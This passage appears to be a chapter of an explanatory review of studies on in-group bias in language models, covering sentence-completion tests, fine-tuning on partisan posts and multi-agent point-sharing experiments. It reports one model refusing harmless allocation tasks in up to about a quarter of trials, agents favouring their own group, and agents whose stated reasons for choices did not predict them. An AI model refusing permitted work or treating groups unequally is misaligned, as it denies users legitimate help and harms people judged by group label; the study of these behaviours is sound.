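Changing a model's training text is a more direct test of imitation than changing the incentives in a game. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", a task with no payoffs. They compared the completions with human writing, then trained some of the models on different text to see whether the bias changed.

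### Completing "We are" and "They are"

Base models can complete sentences without instructions. For each model, Hu and colleagues collected 1,000 sentences with each beginning, after discarding very short sentences and near-repetitions. A separate sentiment classifier then labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. It labelled a GPT-2 model's description of "us" as a group of talented young people positive, and a BLOOM model's apology to a customer negative, although an apology is not an attack on one's own group.

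Chat models needed a different prompt. When given only the opening words of a sentence, GPT-4 typically responded with a request for the user to finish it. When instructed to complete the sentence, it kept producing similar sentences about being ready for any challenge. The researchers therefore gave chat models a random sentence from the web as context and asked for a new sentence with the required opening words.

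Hu and colleagues call it in-group solidarity when "We are" sentences are positive more often than "They are" sentences, and out-group hostility when "They are" sentences are negative more often than "We are" sentences. Both measures compare the same two sets of sentences without a neutral baseline, so "positivity gap" and "negativity gap" are safer names.

Of the 56 models prompted with only "We are" or "They are", 52 had a positivity gap and 50 had a negativity gap. Across these models, the odds of a sentence being positive were 93% higher for "We are" than for "They are", and the odds of it being negative were 115% higher for "They are" than for "We are".

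The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The necessary counts are in an earlier preprint with the same title, by Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), which covered 56 models. The smallest GPT-2 model wrote 482 positive sentences out of 1,000 about "us" and 271 out of 1,000 about "them":

- odds for "We are": 482/518 = 0.93
- odds for "They are": 271/729 = 0.37
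- odds ratio: 0.93/0.37 = 2.5

The odds of a positive sentence are 150% higher for "We are", but positive sentences are only 78% more common. The preprint's odds ratio is 2.53 because it also adjusts for sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

The pooled results shrink in the same way. About 48% of "We are" sentences were positive and 12% were negative, compared with 32% and 22% of "They are" sentences. So the models wrote positively about "them" more often than negatively.

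A high odds ratio can also make a model's output look more hostile than it is. LLaMA-13B had a ratio of 7.9 for negative sentences, one of the highest in the study, yet only 141 of its 1,000 "They are" sentences were negative, about half as many as GPT-2's 275. Its ratio was high because it wrote just 20 negative sentences about "us".

### Human writing and instruction tuning

For a human baseline, Hu and colleagues took sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are" from four collections of web text that developers commonly use to train models. "We are" sentences were 68% more likely to be positive, and "They are" sentences 70% more likely to be negative (69% in the preprint). The positivity gap was statistically indistinguishable from the human average for 44 of the 56 models, and the negativity gap was for 42.

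The imitation explanation predicts this similarity, but the match is not exact. In the preprint's pooled results for all the models, both gaps were significantly larger than in the web text. The models may exaggerate common patterns in what they learned. The researchers' method of generating sentences could also contribute, since it usually excluded the least likely words. The baseline also varies, with odds ratios for negative sentences ranging from 1.43 in one collection to 2.21 in another. Larger models had a very slightly larger negativity gap than smaller ones, and about the same positivity gap.

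Most instruction-tuned models had smaller gaps. GPT-4 showed practically no bias, with odds ratios of 1.04 for positive sentences and 1.00 for negative ones. However, the instruction-tuned models also received a different prompt, and the choice of prompt strongly affected the results for a few models that could answer both. The largest Dolly 2.0 model had a positivity ratio of 1.96 with the bare words and 0.99 with the longer prompt. For Google's text-bison, the longer prompt raised the ratio from 0.96 to 1.54.

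A fairer comparison is between base models and instruction-tuned versions that can also complete the bare words. In three such pairs of model families, tuning reduced the odds ratio for negative sentences by about a quarter but had no significant effect on the positivity gap. Models trained further on human preferences had smaller gaps than their base models for both positive and negative sentences, but the prompts again differed.

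### Adding and removing partisan posts

Savcisens (2025) writes in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on the study, that the models probably acquired these prejudices from biased training data. Training a large model from scratch on unbiased text would have been too expensive, so Hu and colleagues tested the influence of training data by fine-tuning existing models (training them a little further on new text). They used Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats to fine-tune 12 small models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families.

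Before fine-tuning, these models' "We are" sentences were 86% more likely to be positive and their "They are" sentences 83% more likely to be negative. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 361% and 550%. For example, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Republican posts completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America".

The preprint's regression results suggest that the positivity gap grew mostly because the models became more hostile to the out-group, not because they praised their own side more. Fine-tuning cut the odds that a "They are" sentence was positive by 59% and left the odds for "We are" sentences almost unchanged. The odds of a negative sentence doubled for "We are" and rose about sevenfold for "They are". These changes are measured against the models before fine-tuning, a baseline that the original test lacked.

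Hu and colleagues then looked for the part of the data responsible for the bias. They used word lists to find sentences in the posts that mentioned "us" or "them", and a sentiment program to identify which of these were positive about the in-group or negative about the out-group. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on the full set of posts and on versions with half or all of either or both kinds of sentence removed. Removing half made little difference, and removing all of one kind reduced the bias further. Removing all of both kinds brought the bias to or below the level of the original GPT-2 and almost eliminated the positivity gap.

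In *AI Mirrors Human Bias*, Devitt quotes one of the researchers as saying that removing in-group solidarity from the training data also reduced out-group hostility, which suggests that the two are linked. Part of this link may be arithmetical, because the negativity gap compares "They are" sentences with "We are" sentences. A model that has seen fewer positive sentences about "us" may write more negative "We are" sentences, which would narrow the gap even if its sentences about "them" did not change.

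The experiment shows that training text can instil this bias and that a recognisable part of the text is responsible. GPT-2's original bias probably also came from its training text, given the resemblance to web text, but the experiment did not test this because the researchers did not alter the text used in the model's first training stage.

### Conversations with real users

To see whether the bias appears outside experiments, Hu and colleagues searched two large public collections of conversations between people and chat models, and found about 25,400 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". The models' "We are" sentences were 80% more likely to be positive than their "They are" sentences, which were 57% more likely to be negative. For the users' sentences, the figures were 86% and 158%.

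One of the collections contains only conversations with ChatGPT, including GPT-4, which had shown almost no bias in the controlled test. Hu and colleagues suggest that users' own bias may influence the models, or that the effects of tuning weaken over a long conversation. It is also unclear whom "we" refers to in a chat model's output. A model drafting a bakery advertisement will write "We are proud of our bread" on the baker's behalf, and that sentence counts towards the positivity gap.

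### Later audits

*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the method in Mandarin to ten models from Chinese developers. Nearly all had gaps in the same direction as the English models, but many odds ratios were only between 1.0 and 1.2. A ratio of 1.2 would raise a 30% chance of a positive sentence to 34%. Base models had larger negativity gaps than positivity gaps, and instruction tuning often reduced both. Tuning had less effect on toxicity scores, which rate rude or disrespectful language from 0 to 1. These scores were typically 0.01 to 0.04 higher for "them".

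The researchers also named 240 specific groups. In one base model, both gaps were large for groups defined by gender, race or nationality, with odds ratios typically above 1.4. The gaps were small or reversed for groups defined by ethnicity or education. For groups defined by sexual orientation, "we" sentences were the more toxic ones. A uniform preference for "us" would not produce these differences. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers' safety training protects some groups more than others, but that explanation is less convincing for a base model, which has not had the usual tuning.

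Written Mandarin has separate forms of "they" for women and for men or mixed groups. Several models wrote more toxic sentences with the feminine form. Both forms refer to an out-group, so attitudes to women, or the contexts in which people use the feminine form, must also affect the results.

In Chinese conversations with ChatGPT, the users showed no significant gap of either kind, but the model did. Liu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, but if it is reliable, the model was not simply copying its users.

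*Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) found the familiar pattern of favouring in-groups over out-groups in models including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1 and Grok-3.0. Models told to adopt a conservative persona were more hostile to out-groups, while those told to adopt a liberal persona were more positive about in-groups. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the study is weak evidence about the systems people use now.

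In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked for the bias inside four older models. They estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributed to the bias by comparing a normal sentence with one in which a meaningless placeholder replaced the group's name. In the smallest GPT-2 model, 76% of the 300 most important connections for positive "we" sentences were also among the 300 most important for negative "they" sentences. In Llama-3 8B, the overlap was only 33%, so in-group positivity and out-group negativity seem to be partly separate processes in that model.

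The researchers could not cleanly remove the bias. When they replaced the signals on the most important 1% of connections in Llama-3, the bias score fell by 35.6%, compared with 9.9% for the same number of random connections. But the model also became much worse at judging grammar, choosing sensible continuations and predicting ordinary text. Further training on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test sentences, changed which connections mattered, especially in the larger models. These results would make sense if the bias were part of a model's general knowledge of how people use "we" and "they", rather than a distinct attitude to groups.

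### Whether the pronouns measure group bias

People often write "we are" to present themselves well, for instance on a company website or in a job application. They may write "they are" in a complaint, or to describe objects such as shoes. A model that has learned these habits will write more positively after "We are" even if it has learned nothing about loyalty or prejudice.

Hu and colleagues tested part of this objection in the preprint. They sorted the sentences from 51 models into 60 topics and found that "We are" and "They are" sentences tended to be about different topics. After they adjusted for topic, 44 of the models still had a positivity gap and 37 still had a negativity gap. But 60 topics are too few to separate, for example, an advertisement for a product from a complaint about it.

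The researchers also had the smallest GPT-2 model continue phrases such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", which keep the group the same and change only the point of view. The gaps were similar, so they did not arise merely because "they" tends to refer to less popular groups. However, the result fits self-presentation just as well as in-group favouritism, since people have a reason to describe their own group favourably.

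A more basic difficulty is that a base model completing "We are" continues the text as some imagined writer might, so "we" refers to that writer's group rather than to one the model belongs to. The preceding text also matters. When Hu and colleagues placed the words after dialogues between people and an AI assistant, all the base models they tested had negativity gaps, which were notably larger than their positivity gaps. The researchers suspect that negative remarks about other people in those dialogues were responsible, which would mean the models were partly following the immediate context.

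Researchers could help separate these possibilities by adding a neutral comparison, such as sentences that begin "The people there are", which don't indicate whether the writer belongs to the group. The gap would come from negativity about "them" if these sentences were as positive as "We are" sentences, and from positivity about "us" if they were only as positive as "They are" sentences.

### Assigned identities

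Researchers can also give a model a group identity by assigning it a persona. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama 2 to rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with statements of individualist and collectivist values. They then repeated the questions after telling the model to be a person who attached far more importance to individualism (in English, French and German) or to collectivism (in Chinese, Korean and Japanese).

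When given a persona, the models agreed more with the in-group's values and much less with the out-group's. On average, the fall in agreement with out-group values was 3.45 times as large as the rise for in-group values in ChatGPT, 5.18 times in Gemini and 1.84 times in Llama. Dong and colleagues conclude that out-group bias was stronger than in-group bias.

The scale itself may explain this difference. Without a persona, ChatGPT already agreed with almost everything. Its average score for individualism in English was 7.00, so it could rise by at most 2 points, while its score for collectivism was 7.37 and could fall by more than 6. The table shows how much of the available room each change used:

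| Language | In-group values | Share of possible rise | Out-group values | Share of possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.00 to 8.49 | 75% | 7.37 to 3.41 | 62% |
| French | 6.67 to 8.75 | 89% | 7.08 to 1.39 | 94% |
| German | 7.75 to 8.73 | 78% | 7.54 to 3.34 | 64% |
| Chinese | 7.54 to 8.57 | 71% | 7.66 to 4.15 | 53% |
| Korean | 8.06 to 8.49 | 46% | 7.46 to 4.14 | 51% |
| Japanese | 7.74 to 8.59 | 67% | 7.89 to 4.84 | 44% |

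On this measure, the in-group change was larger in four of the six languages. A political version of the experiment gave a similar result. On a scale from −3 to 3, ChatGPT started at 2.15 for liberal values and −1.52 for conservative ones, which left a Republican persona plenty of room to move both scores. The persona lowered the liberal score by 1.79 and raised the conservative score by 1.71, almost the same amount. *Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that also covered gender, reports that out-group bias was as strong as in-group favouritism.

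It is doubtful that the cultural experiment measured group bias. The persona's description specifies which values the person puts first, so a model that rejects the opposite values is following its instructions. Removing the words "individualism" and "collectivism" from the personas reduced the changes but left the description of the values in place. The statements were also about ideas, and rejecting collectivism is different from treating collectivists badly.

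A model can also describe a bias without sharing it. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025), models estimated how intensely one person would judge another's emotions to be. The estimates were higher on average when both people had the same race, nationality or religion. If people do empathise less with outsiders, such predictions are accurate, and we cannot infer from them whether the model itself would treat outsiders worse.

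None of these sentence-completion tests directly measures how a model treats different groups. A model that completes "They are" with an insult might still divide money fairly between groups or give outsiders' answers as much weight as anyone else's.

### Bias without biased writing

Filtering out hostile sentences may not remove every bias that models can learn from text. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The models began to favour Tenits, even though the larger amount alone explains that preference.

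Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models research papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed in their own choices, even though the papers described it as a bias. A model might similarly learn favouritism from a neutral or critical account of Tajfel's experiments, which a filter based on sentiment would not remove. This is only an analogy, because Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments concerned money and the information was in the prompt, not in the training data.

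Language models can develop group biases that do not depend on existing prejudice. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models assign tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ in any relevant way. The models still developed biases about the groups and gave them very different tasks. Their allocations were less fair than those of human participants, and newer and larger models did worse.

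The researchers connect this to the trade-off between trying new options and repeating what has worked, known as exploration and exploitation. A model that settles on the first group to succeed at a task never learns that the others are just as good, much like the agents in the boat race. Since the groups were invented, the models cannot have copied these particular prejudices from their training text, although they may have learned from it to generalise so quickly. The bias is between groups the models don't belong to, so it is closer to statistical discrimination than to in-group favouritism.

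## Point-sharing experiments with arbitrary groups

To test how language models treat groups, not just how they write about them, researchers have given the models point-sharing tasks like Tajfel's. In most of these experiments, each model makes a single decision with no points of its own at stake, and it usually favours its own group. Yujiao Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave agents a shared past and a reason to keep the points for themselves. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* concludes that agents mostly copy the behaviour they have observed.

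### Single decisions that cost nothing

*Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) was an early attempt to test language models for social preferences. Chen cites it for the finding that group labels have a stronger influence on more capable models.

The best-known one-shot test is Messi Lee's *Toward a social psychology of AI* (September 2026). Lee sorted agents into arbitrary groups and had them make a single allocation, and they favoured their own group. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that arbitrary assignment reproduces the minimal-group effect in language models. According to Chen, members of a minority group showed more bias. But Lee's agents had never interacted with the peers they judged, and they lost nothing by favouring one of them. The experiment shows that a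 group label can influence an agent's choice when it has no other reason to prefer either option.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, followed Tajfel's booklets more closely. They sorted 64 agents into two groups and had each agent choose one of 13 pairs of payments, where more for one recipient always meant less for the other. Depending on the exchange rate, an outsider lost twice as much as a group member gained, the same amount, or half as much. The agents also divided points between two recipients from the same group. Compared with this baseline, they shifted points towards their own group at all three exchange rates. A preference for the largest total can't explain this, because favouring the group member lowers the total when the outsider loses twice as much as the member gains. Wang and colleagues believe that the models absorbed the bias from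 human data, but this experiment did not test that.

Some models refuse to take part. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, declined to divide points between the Klee and Kandinsky groups in 14.4% of trials, and in 23.8% when the prompt named the experiment. For fictional groups formed by a coin flip, naming the experiment reduced refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. Giving the model a one-sentence personality, whether agreeable or disagreeable, nearly eliminated refusals for the painters' groups. Refusals make averages hard to compare. If a model refuses most often when it would otherwise have discriminated, its remaining answers will make it look fairer than it is.

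### Ten rounds in a society of eight

Chen's agents share points for ten rounds before the test begins. Each society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, which Chen reshuffled for every society so that no name would acquire a meaning. The agents know each other only by codes from A1 to A8. In each round, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent's history is a log of what it gave and received, who was involved and which groups they belonged to. After ten rounds, the log contains about thirty events.

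Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions, without remembering the previous ones. The decisions come in matched pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether the agent can see its history or the recipients' groups. Favouritism is the number of points the agent gives to the group member minus the number it gives to the outsider. Two comparisons matter most:

- The label effect is how much favouritism increases when labels are visible, for agents without a history.
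- The history effect is how much favouritism increases when agents also have their history, with labels visible in both cases.

Chen used two versions of the task. In the costless version, the agent must give away all ten points and is told in the prompt that it will receive nothing however it divides them. In the costly version, it can keep any number of the points.

GPT-4.1 mini responds more to labels when giving doesn't reduce its own points, and more to history when it does. In the first version, the label effect is 6.23 points. If the model would have split the points evenly without labels, this means it gives about 8.1 to the group member and 1.9 to the outsider. Ten rounds of history add only 0.42 points, which could be chance. In the second version, the label effect falls to 1.84 and the history effect rises to 3.77. A researcher who ran only the first version would conclude that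 the agents ignore experience, even though history has about twice the effect of the label in the second.

Chen ran both versions on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. These are the results for some of them:

| Model | Costless: label effect | Costless: history effect | Costly: label effect | Costly: history effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.55 | −1.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
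| GPT-4o | 3.80 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 2.45 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Most models resembled GPT-4.1 mini. When they could not keep points, 12 of the OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points, and the effect shrank for all 12 when they could. When models could keep points, the history effect was positive for 13 of the 15 and about 3.5 to 8 points for 11 of them. But o3 also responded strongly to history when it could not keep points, and GPT-5.4 still had a large label effect when it could. Three of the newest models always split the points almost evenly.

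### What the cost changes

Chen changed the prompt one phrase at a time to find out why labels have such a large effect when the agent has no points of its own at stake. With the original wording, the agent gave all ten points to one recipient in more than half of its decisions. This fell to 25% when Chen deleted the reminder that the agent would receive nothing either way, and to zero when the agent could keep points. Chen thinks that choosing between two labelled recipients with nothing to gain or lose encourages the model to act out its group membership.

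The same objection might apply to the boys in Tajfel's experiments, whose choices also cost them nothing. But people still favour their own group slightly in dictator games, where whatever they give comes out of their own money.

The label effect falls partly because an agent that keeps some of its points has fewer to divide, so the gap between what the two recipients get will usually be smaller even if the agent favours the group member just as strongly. When Chen added the option to keep points, agents kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6. If they would have split the remaining points evenly without labels, the group member received about 4.3 points and the outsider about 1.7. The group member therefore still received about 72% of the points given away, compared with 81% for GPT-4.1 mini when it had no option to keep points.

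The history effect has the same weakness. Agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, depending on the model. With a history, all but two of the OpenAI models kept no more than 2.8. A model that always gave its own group the same share of the points it gave away would show more favouritism after ten rounds only because it gave away more. Terra's label and history effects in the costly version add up to all ten points. It may have favoured its group just as completely before it had a history, but given away far fewer points.

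Chen attributes the small history effects in the costless task to a ceiling, since an agent that already gives its group nearly everything cannot give it much more. This explanation fits Terra, but GPT-4.1 mini started almost four points below the ceiling and still rose very little.

Other results support the idea that the agents respond to experience. For most models, the history effect grew with the number of rounds. Terra's effect peaked after two rounds, while the effects for GPT-4.1 and o3 were still changing after ten. GPT-4.1 mini's history effect was 5.95 points in societies with two agents per group and 3.49 with nine per group, perhaps because larger groups are harder to reconstruct from a log. Minority members were more affected than majority members, as in Lee's one-shot test.

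### The same agents under new names

Agents often kept favouring their group when Chen hid the labels during the test. An agent that has read thirty log entries about A2 and A7 can identify each one's group without seeing the labels, which could explain this. That explanation is simpler than the one Chen attributes to earlier work, which took this kind of result as evidence of a lasting bias that audits miss. Chen cites Lee (2026), *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, a simulation of 500 turns.

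To test whether the agents were recognising individual recipients, Chen gave the same two recipients new random codes and left the old ones in the agent's history, so the agent could no longer connect either recipient with anything in it. With labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5, which showed that the agents had been recognising individuals.

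With labels visible, the new codes made almost no difference for 11 models, so those agents treated an unfamiliar member of their group much like one they knew. They treated newcomers the same way. When two strangers joined, one from each group, GPT-4.1 mini's history increased its favouritism between them by 3.49 points, nearly as much as between familiar agents. In ordinary use, an agent's experience with a few members of a group can therefore affect how it treats agents it has never met, as long as the label is visible.

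### Scripted histories

In live societies, most groups favour themselves and every agent sees much the same history, so researchers cannot tell what agents learn from it. Chen therefore wrote ten-round histories with different patterns. In one, each group favours itself; in another, everyone splits the points evenly; and in a third, the agent's own group favours the other group.

A fourth history sets individuals against their groups. Each group favours itself, but the group member whom the agent will have to judge has given it only 0 to 2 points every time, while the outsider has given it 8 to 10. All the decisions below used the costly task with labels hidden, so a negative number means that the agent gave more to the outsider:

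| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy group member, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 | −5.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
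| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All 18 models followed the direction of the first three histories. Greater generosity cannot explain this, because it would not make an agent favour the other group. Chen points out that the models are also unlikely to have been just repeating the result of Tajfel's experiments, since those experiments give no reason to favour the other group.

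The table also allows a rough check for a fixed preference, if we assume that an agent copies what it has seen and adds a constant bonus for its own group. If the first and third histories are equally one-sided in opposite directions, the copied parts cancel, and the average of the two results is the bonus. It is 0.9 points for Haiku and 0.5 for GPT-4.1 mini, but less than 0.1 for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Terra. Once these last three models have seen how their group behaves, they show little or no in-group favouritism beyond what copying explains.

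### Individual records and group labels

In the fourth history, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured the stingy member of their own group. More capable models are probably better at tracking who did what, and tracking individuals also reduced the boat-race agents' reliance on colour.

This result depends partly on hiding the labels. When Chen showed them, GPT-4.1 went from favouring the outsider by 1.6 points to favouring the group member by 0.5, and GPT-4o went from favouring the outsider by 1.3 to favouring the group member by 1.4. Both models could evidently use the individual records, but a visible label outweighed them.

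In the live societies, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. The splits stayed even because every copy began with an even split and then saw the others do the same. But Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a history in which groups favoured themselves. Its favouritism was 5.0 points when Chen showed it only the others' allocations from that history, and 0.2 points when it saw only its own. An evaluation that tested Astra only among its own copies would miss this favouritism. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly.

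Claude Opus 5.5 barely favoured its own group after watching the groups favour themselves, but it gave more to outsiders after watching its own group do so. It also rewarded the generous outsider. Anthropic's training may have made the model reluctant to favour its own group, although Chen's experiment does not test this.

### Conformity or repayment

Chen's explanation is norm conformity, meaning that agents do what they have seen others in the setting do. But an agent's log covers mainly the exchanges it took part in, so it learns mostly how its group has treated it. Members of its own group have been more generous to it than outsiders when each group favours itself, and less generous when its group favours the other side. An agent that repaid generosity would therefore behave much like one that conformed, and would also reward the generous outsider.

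The histories that contained only the agent's own allocations help to separate the two explanations. They showed the agent favouring its group, but included no allocations by others for it to repay or imitate. Thirteen of the OpenAI models still favoured their group by at least 4.5 points, which neither repayment nor conformity to others can explain. These models also seem to continue whatever pattern of behaviour is presented as their own. Astra did not continue the pattern, so repayment remains a plausible explanation for its favouritism.

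The favouritism between strangers is also hard to explain as repayment, because neither stranger had given the agent anything. Yamagishi's explanation, an expectation of favours in return, fits poorly too, because no rounds followed the test decisions. A model might still apply a habit that makes sense in longer interactions.

### Betrayal and repair

If agents follow their group's behaviour, a change in that behaviour should affect how they treat all its members. After the ten live rounds, Chen tested this with five scripted rounds in which two named members of the agent's own group targeted it and the rest went along with them. At intervals, the agents made further allocations and rated how strongly they identified with each group. Stated identification is the rating for their own group minus the rating for the other, and ranges from −6 to 6.

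Identification with the group fell by between 3 and 9 points, becoming negative on every OpenAI model. On 12 of the 15 models, agents also gave much less to members of their group who had not targeted them. They kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points rather than giving more to the other group. Watching another member receive the same treatment reduced identification by about half as much.

Chen then tried three ways of repairing the damage. In the first, the two offenders apologised. In the second, they returned the points they had taken. In the third, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Terra, with the final figures taken after 15 uneventful rounds:

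| Response to the betrayal | Identification just after it | Identification at the end | Favouritism at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | −1.3 | 2.3 |
| Apology | −1.3 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| Points returned | −1.3 | 0.3 | 6.9 |
| Public reprimand | −1.2 | 1.6 | 9.3 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models. This is some of the better evidence for conformity, because a reprimand doesn't compensate the victim, and an agent that cared only about repayment should respond more to the returned points. The stronger models still gave the offenders almost nothing, whatever happened after the offence.

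Misconduct that did not involve the agent had a narrower effect. In Chen's experiment, one member of a group was caught cheating in a tournament. Agents on 14 of the 15 models gave that member nothing, but their treatment of the rest of the group changed by less than 1 point on 14 models. On 14 models, nearly all agents gave up a point to disown the cheat in public. Some models were more lenient towards a cheat from their own group than one from the other group, by 1 to 4.3 points.

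When a tournament winner shared the prize with the group, this hardly affected how agents treated the other members, except on the two smallest models. Chen had predicted that seeing one member be generous would make agents more generous to the whole group. To explain the result, Chen suggests that agents learn a norm only from repeated behaviour. That is reasonable, but Chen offered it after seeing the result, and it makes the theory harder to refute unless someone specifies how much repetition is necessary.

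### Leaving the group

Agents rarely left a group that had treated them well. In another experiment, Chen divided societies into a rich, a middle and a poor group and offered every agent a chance to switch groups with its own wealth unchanged. Agents on eight of the OpenAI models never accepted, and agents on six others accepted at most 10% of the time. Poor agents seldom moved to a richer group, and usually said they stayed because fellow members had returned their support. This reason sounds more like repayment than conformity, although a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its choice.

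Invitations affected some models much more than wealth did. When the richest other group invited them, all GPT-4o mini agents moved, along with 93% of GPT-4o agents and about half of GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.1 agents. On six models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, at most 3% of agents moved. The three Claude models each accepted at most 2% of invitations. Weaker models may treat an invitation partly as an instruction, in which case accepting it would be weak evidence about their loyalty.

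Agents' statements about leaving their group poorly predicted whether they left. Chen had one group persecute the agent's group, added a neutral third group, and let agents give up three of their ten points to switch groups. No GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra agent had said beforehand that it would leave, but all of them did. Whatever the model, most agents that left joined the neutral group rather than the persecuting one.

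Chen introduced agents that had changed groups to two strangers, one from the old group and one from the new. On 14 of the 15 models, agents favoured the stranger from the new group, by 9.8 points on Terra. Lasting attachment to the old group would have produced the opposite result. The agents seem to have learned a rule that members favour their own group, and applied it to whichever group they belonged to. The models differed more in how they treated old acquaintances. GPT-5.6 Luna continued to favour members of its former group who had been good to it, while Terra favoured its new group even over old acquaintances.

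### Wording, sample size and imaginary costs

The size of the effects depends heavily on how the prompt presents the information. Chen tried four wordings. GPT-4.1 mini's history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 when the prompt was in ordinary prose, and GPT-4o's fell from 2.45 to 0.58. The history effect stayed above 2 points with every wording on only nine models, all of them stronger ones. Weaker models may have trouble finding the pattern in prose, but their history effect is still not a stable property of the model. The costless label effect was also unstable, and changing "group" to "team" raised it to the maximum of 10 on GPT-5.4 and Terra.

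The study includes about 4,400 societies and 3.3 million calls to the models, but each result comes from only four to eight societies per model. Chen rightly treats each society as a single observation, since its members share a history. Samples of this size are enough to make the large reversals in the scripted histories convincing, but not differences of half a point between models. Fifteen of the 18 models come from one company, and Chen repeated only six of the tests on the Claude models.

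Finally, a model has no use for points, so it loses nothing by giving them away. Raising the total from 4 coins to 100 did not change GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism in proportion to the total. The result may hold for larger stakes, or the model may treat every amount as equally imaginary. The costly task shows how a model responds to the idea of a loss. An experiment with a real loss would have to use something that affects the agent's success, such as the computing time it needs to finish its own task.

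### Where the conformity comes from

Conformity can explain why group favouritism persists but not how it starts, because agents in the first round of a live society have not yet observed any behaviour to copy. The label effect is the most obvious source of the first unequal split. Most of the OpenAI models lean towards their own group as soon as they see labels, and agents then copy the resulting pattern. Astra and Sonnet 5.5 start with even splits, so their agents have only even splits to copy. A small initial bias could therefore determine how a whole society behaves, and the imitation explanation may still account for that bias.

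The tendency to conform could itself come from human text. People often do what others around them do, and they write about it frequently, in fiction and in social psychology textbooks. A model trained to predict what people write would learn that members of a group tend to behave alike. It could then favour outsiders after its group did so, without having learned any preference for its own side. Chen's reversed histories are therefore evidence against models copying human favouritism directly, but they are consistent with models copying human conformity.

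Another possible explanation is that the agents are continuing a pattern, which has little to do with groups. Training to predict text rewards a model for finding and continuing patterns, whether in a conversation, a table of figures or a computer program. A log in which Blue agents repeatedly give Blue agents more points contains such a pattern. Later training may strengthen the habit, since a useful programming assistant follows the conventions of the code it is editing. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options and came to agree without being rewarded for it. Either explanation could also account for that agreement.

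A strategic explanation is harder to support with these experiments, because the points did not affect the models' training. Earlier reinforcement learning could still have taught the models that following local custom is usually rewarded.

Researchers could test for general pattern-matching by rewriting the scripted histories without any social content. For example, the log might show machines in a blue warehouse sending most of their parcels to blue depots, and then ask the model to route the next parcel. If the model continued this pattern as readily as it favours its own group, pattern-matching could explain the favouritism without any conformity learned from people. If it followed the pattern only when the log described members of a group, it would be more likely to have learned the favouritism from human social behaviour. A stronger test would train two models on the same text, but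 remove descriptions of people conforming from one model's copy, and then give both models Chen's histories.

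## Whose answers language models accept

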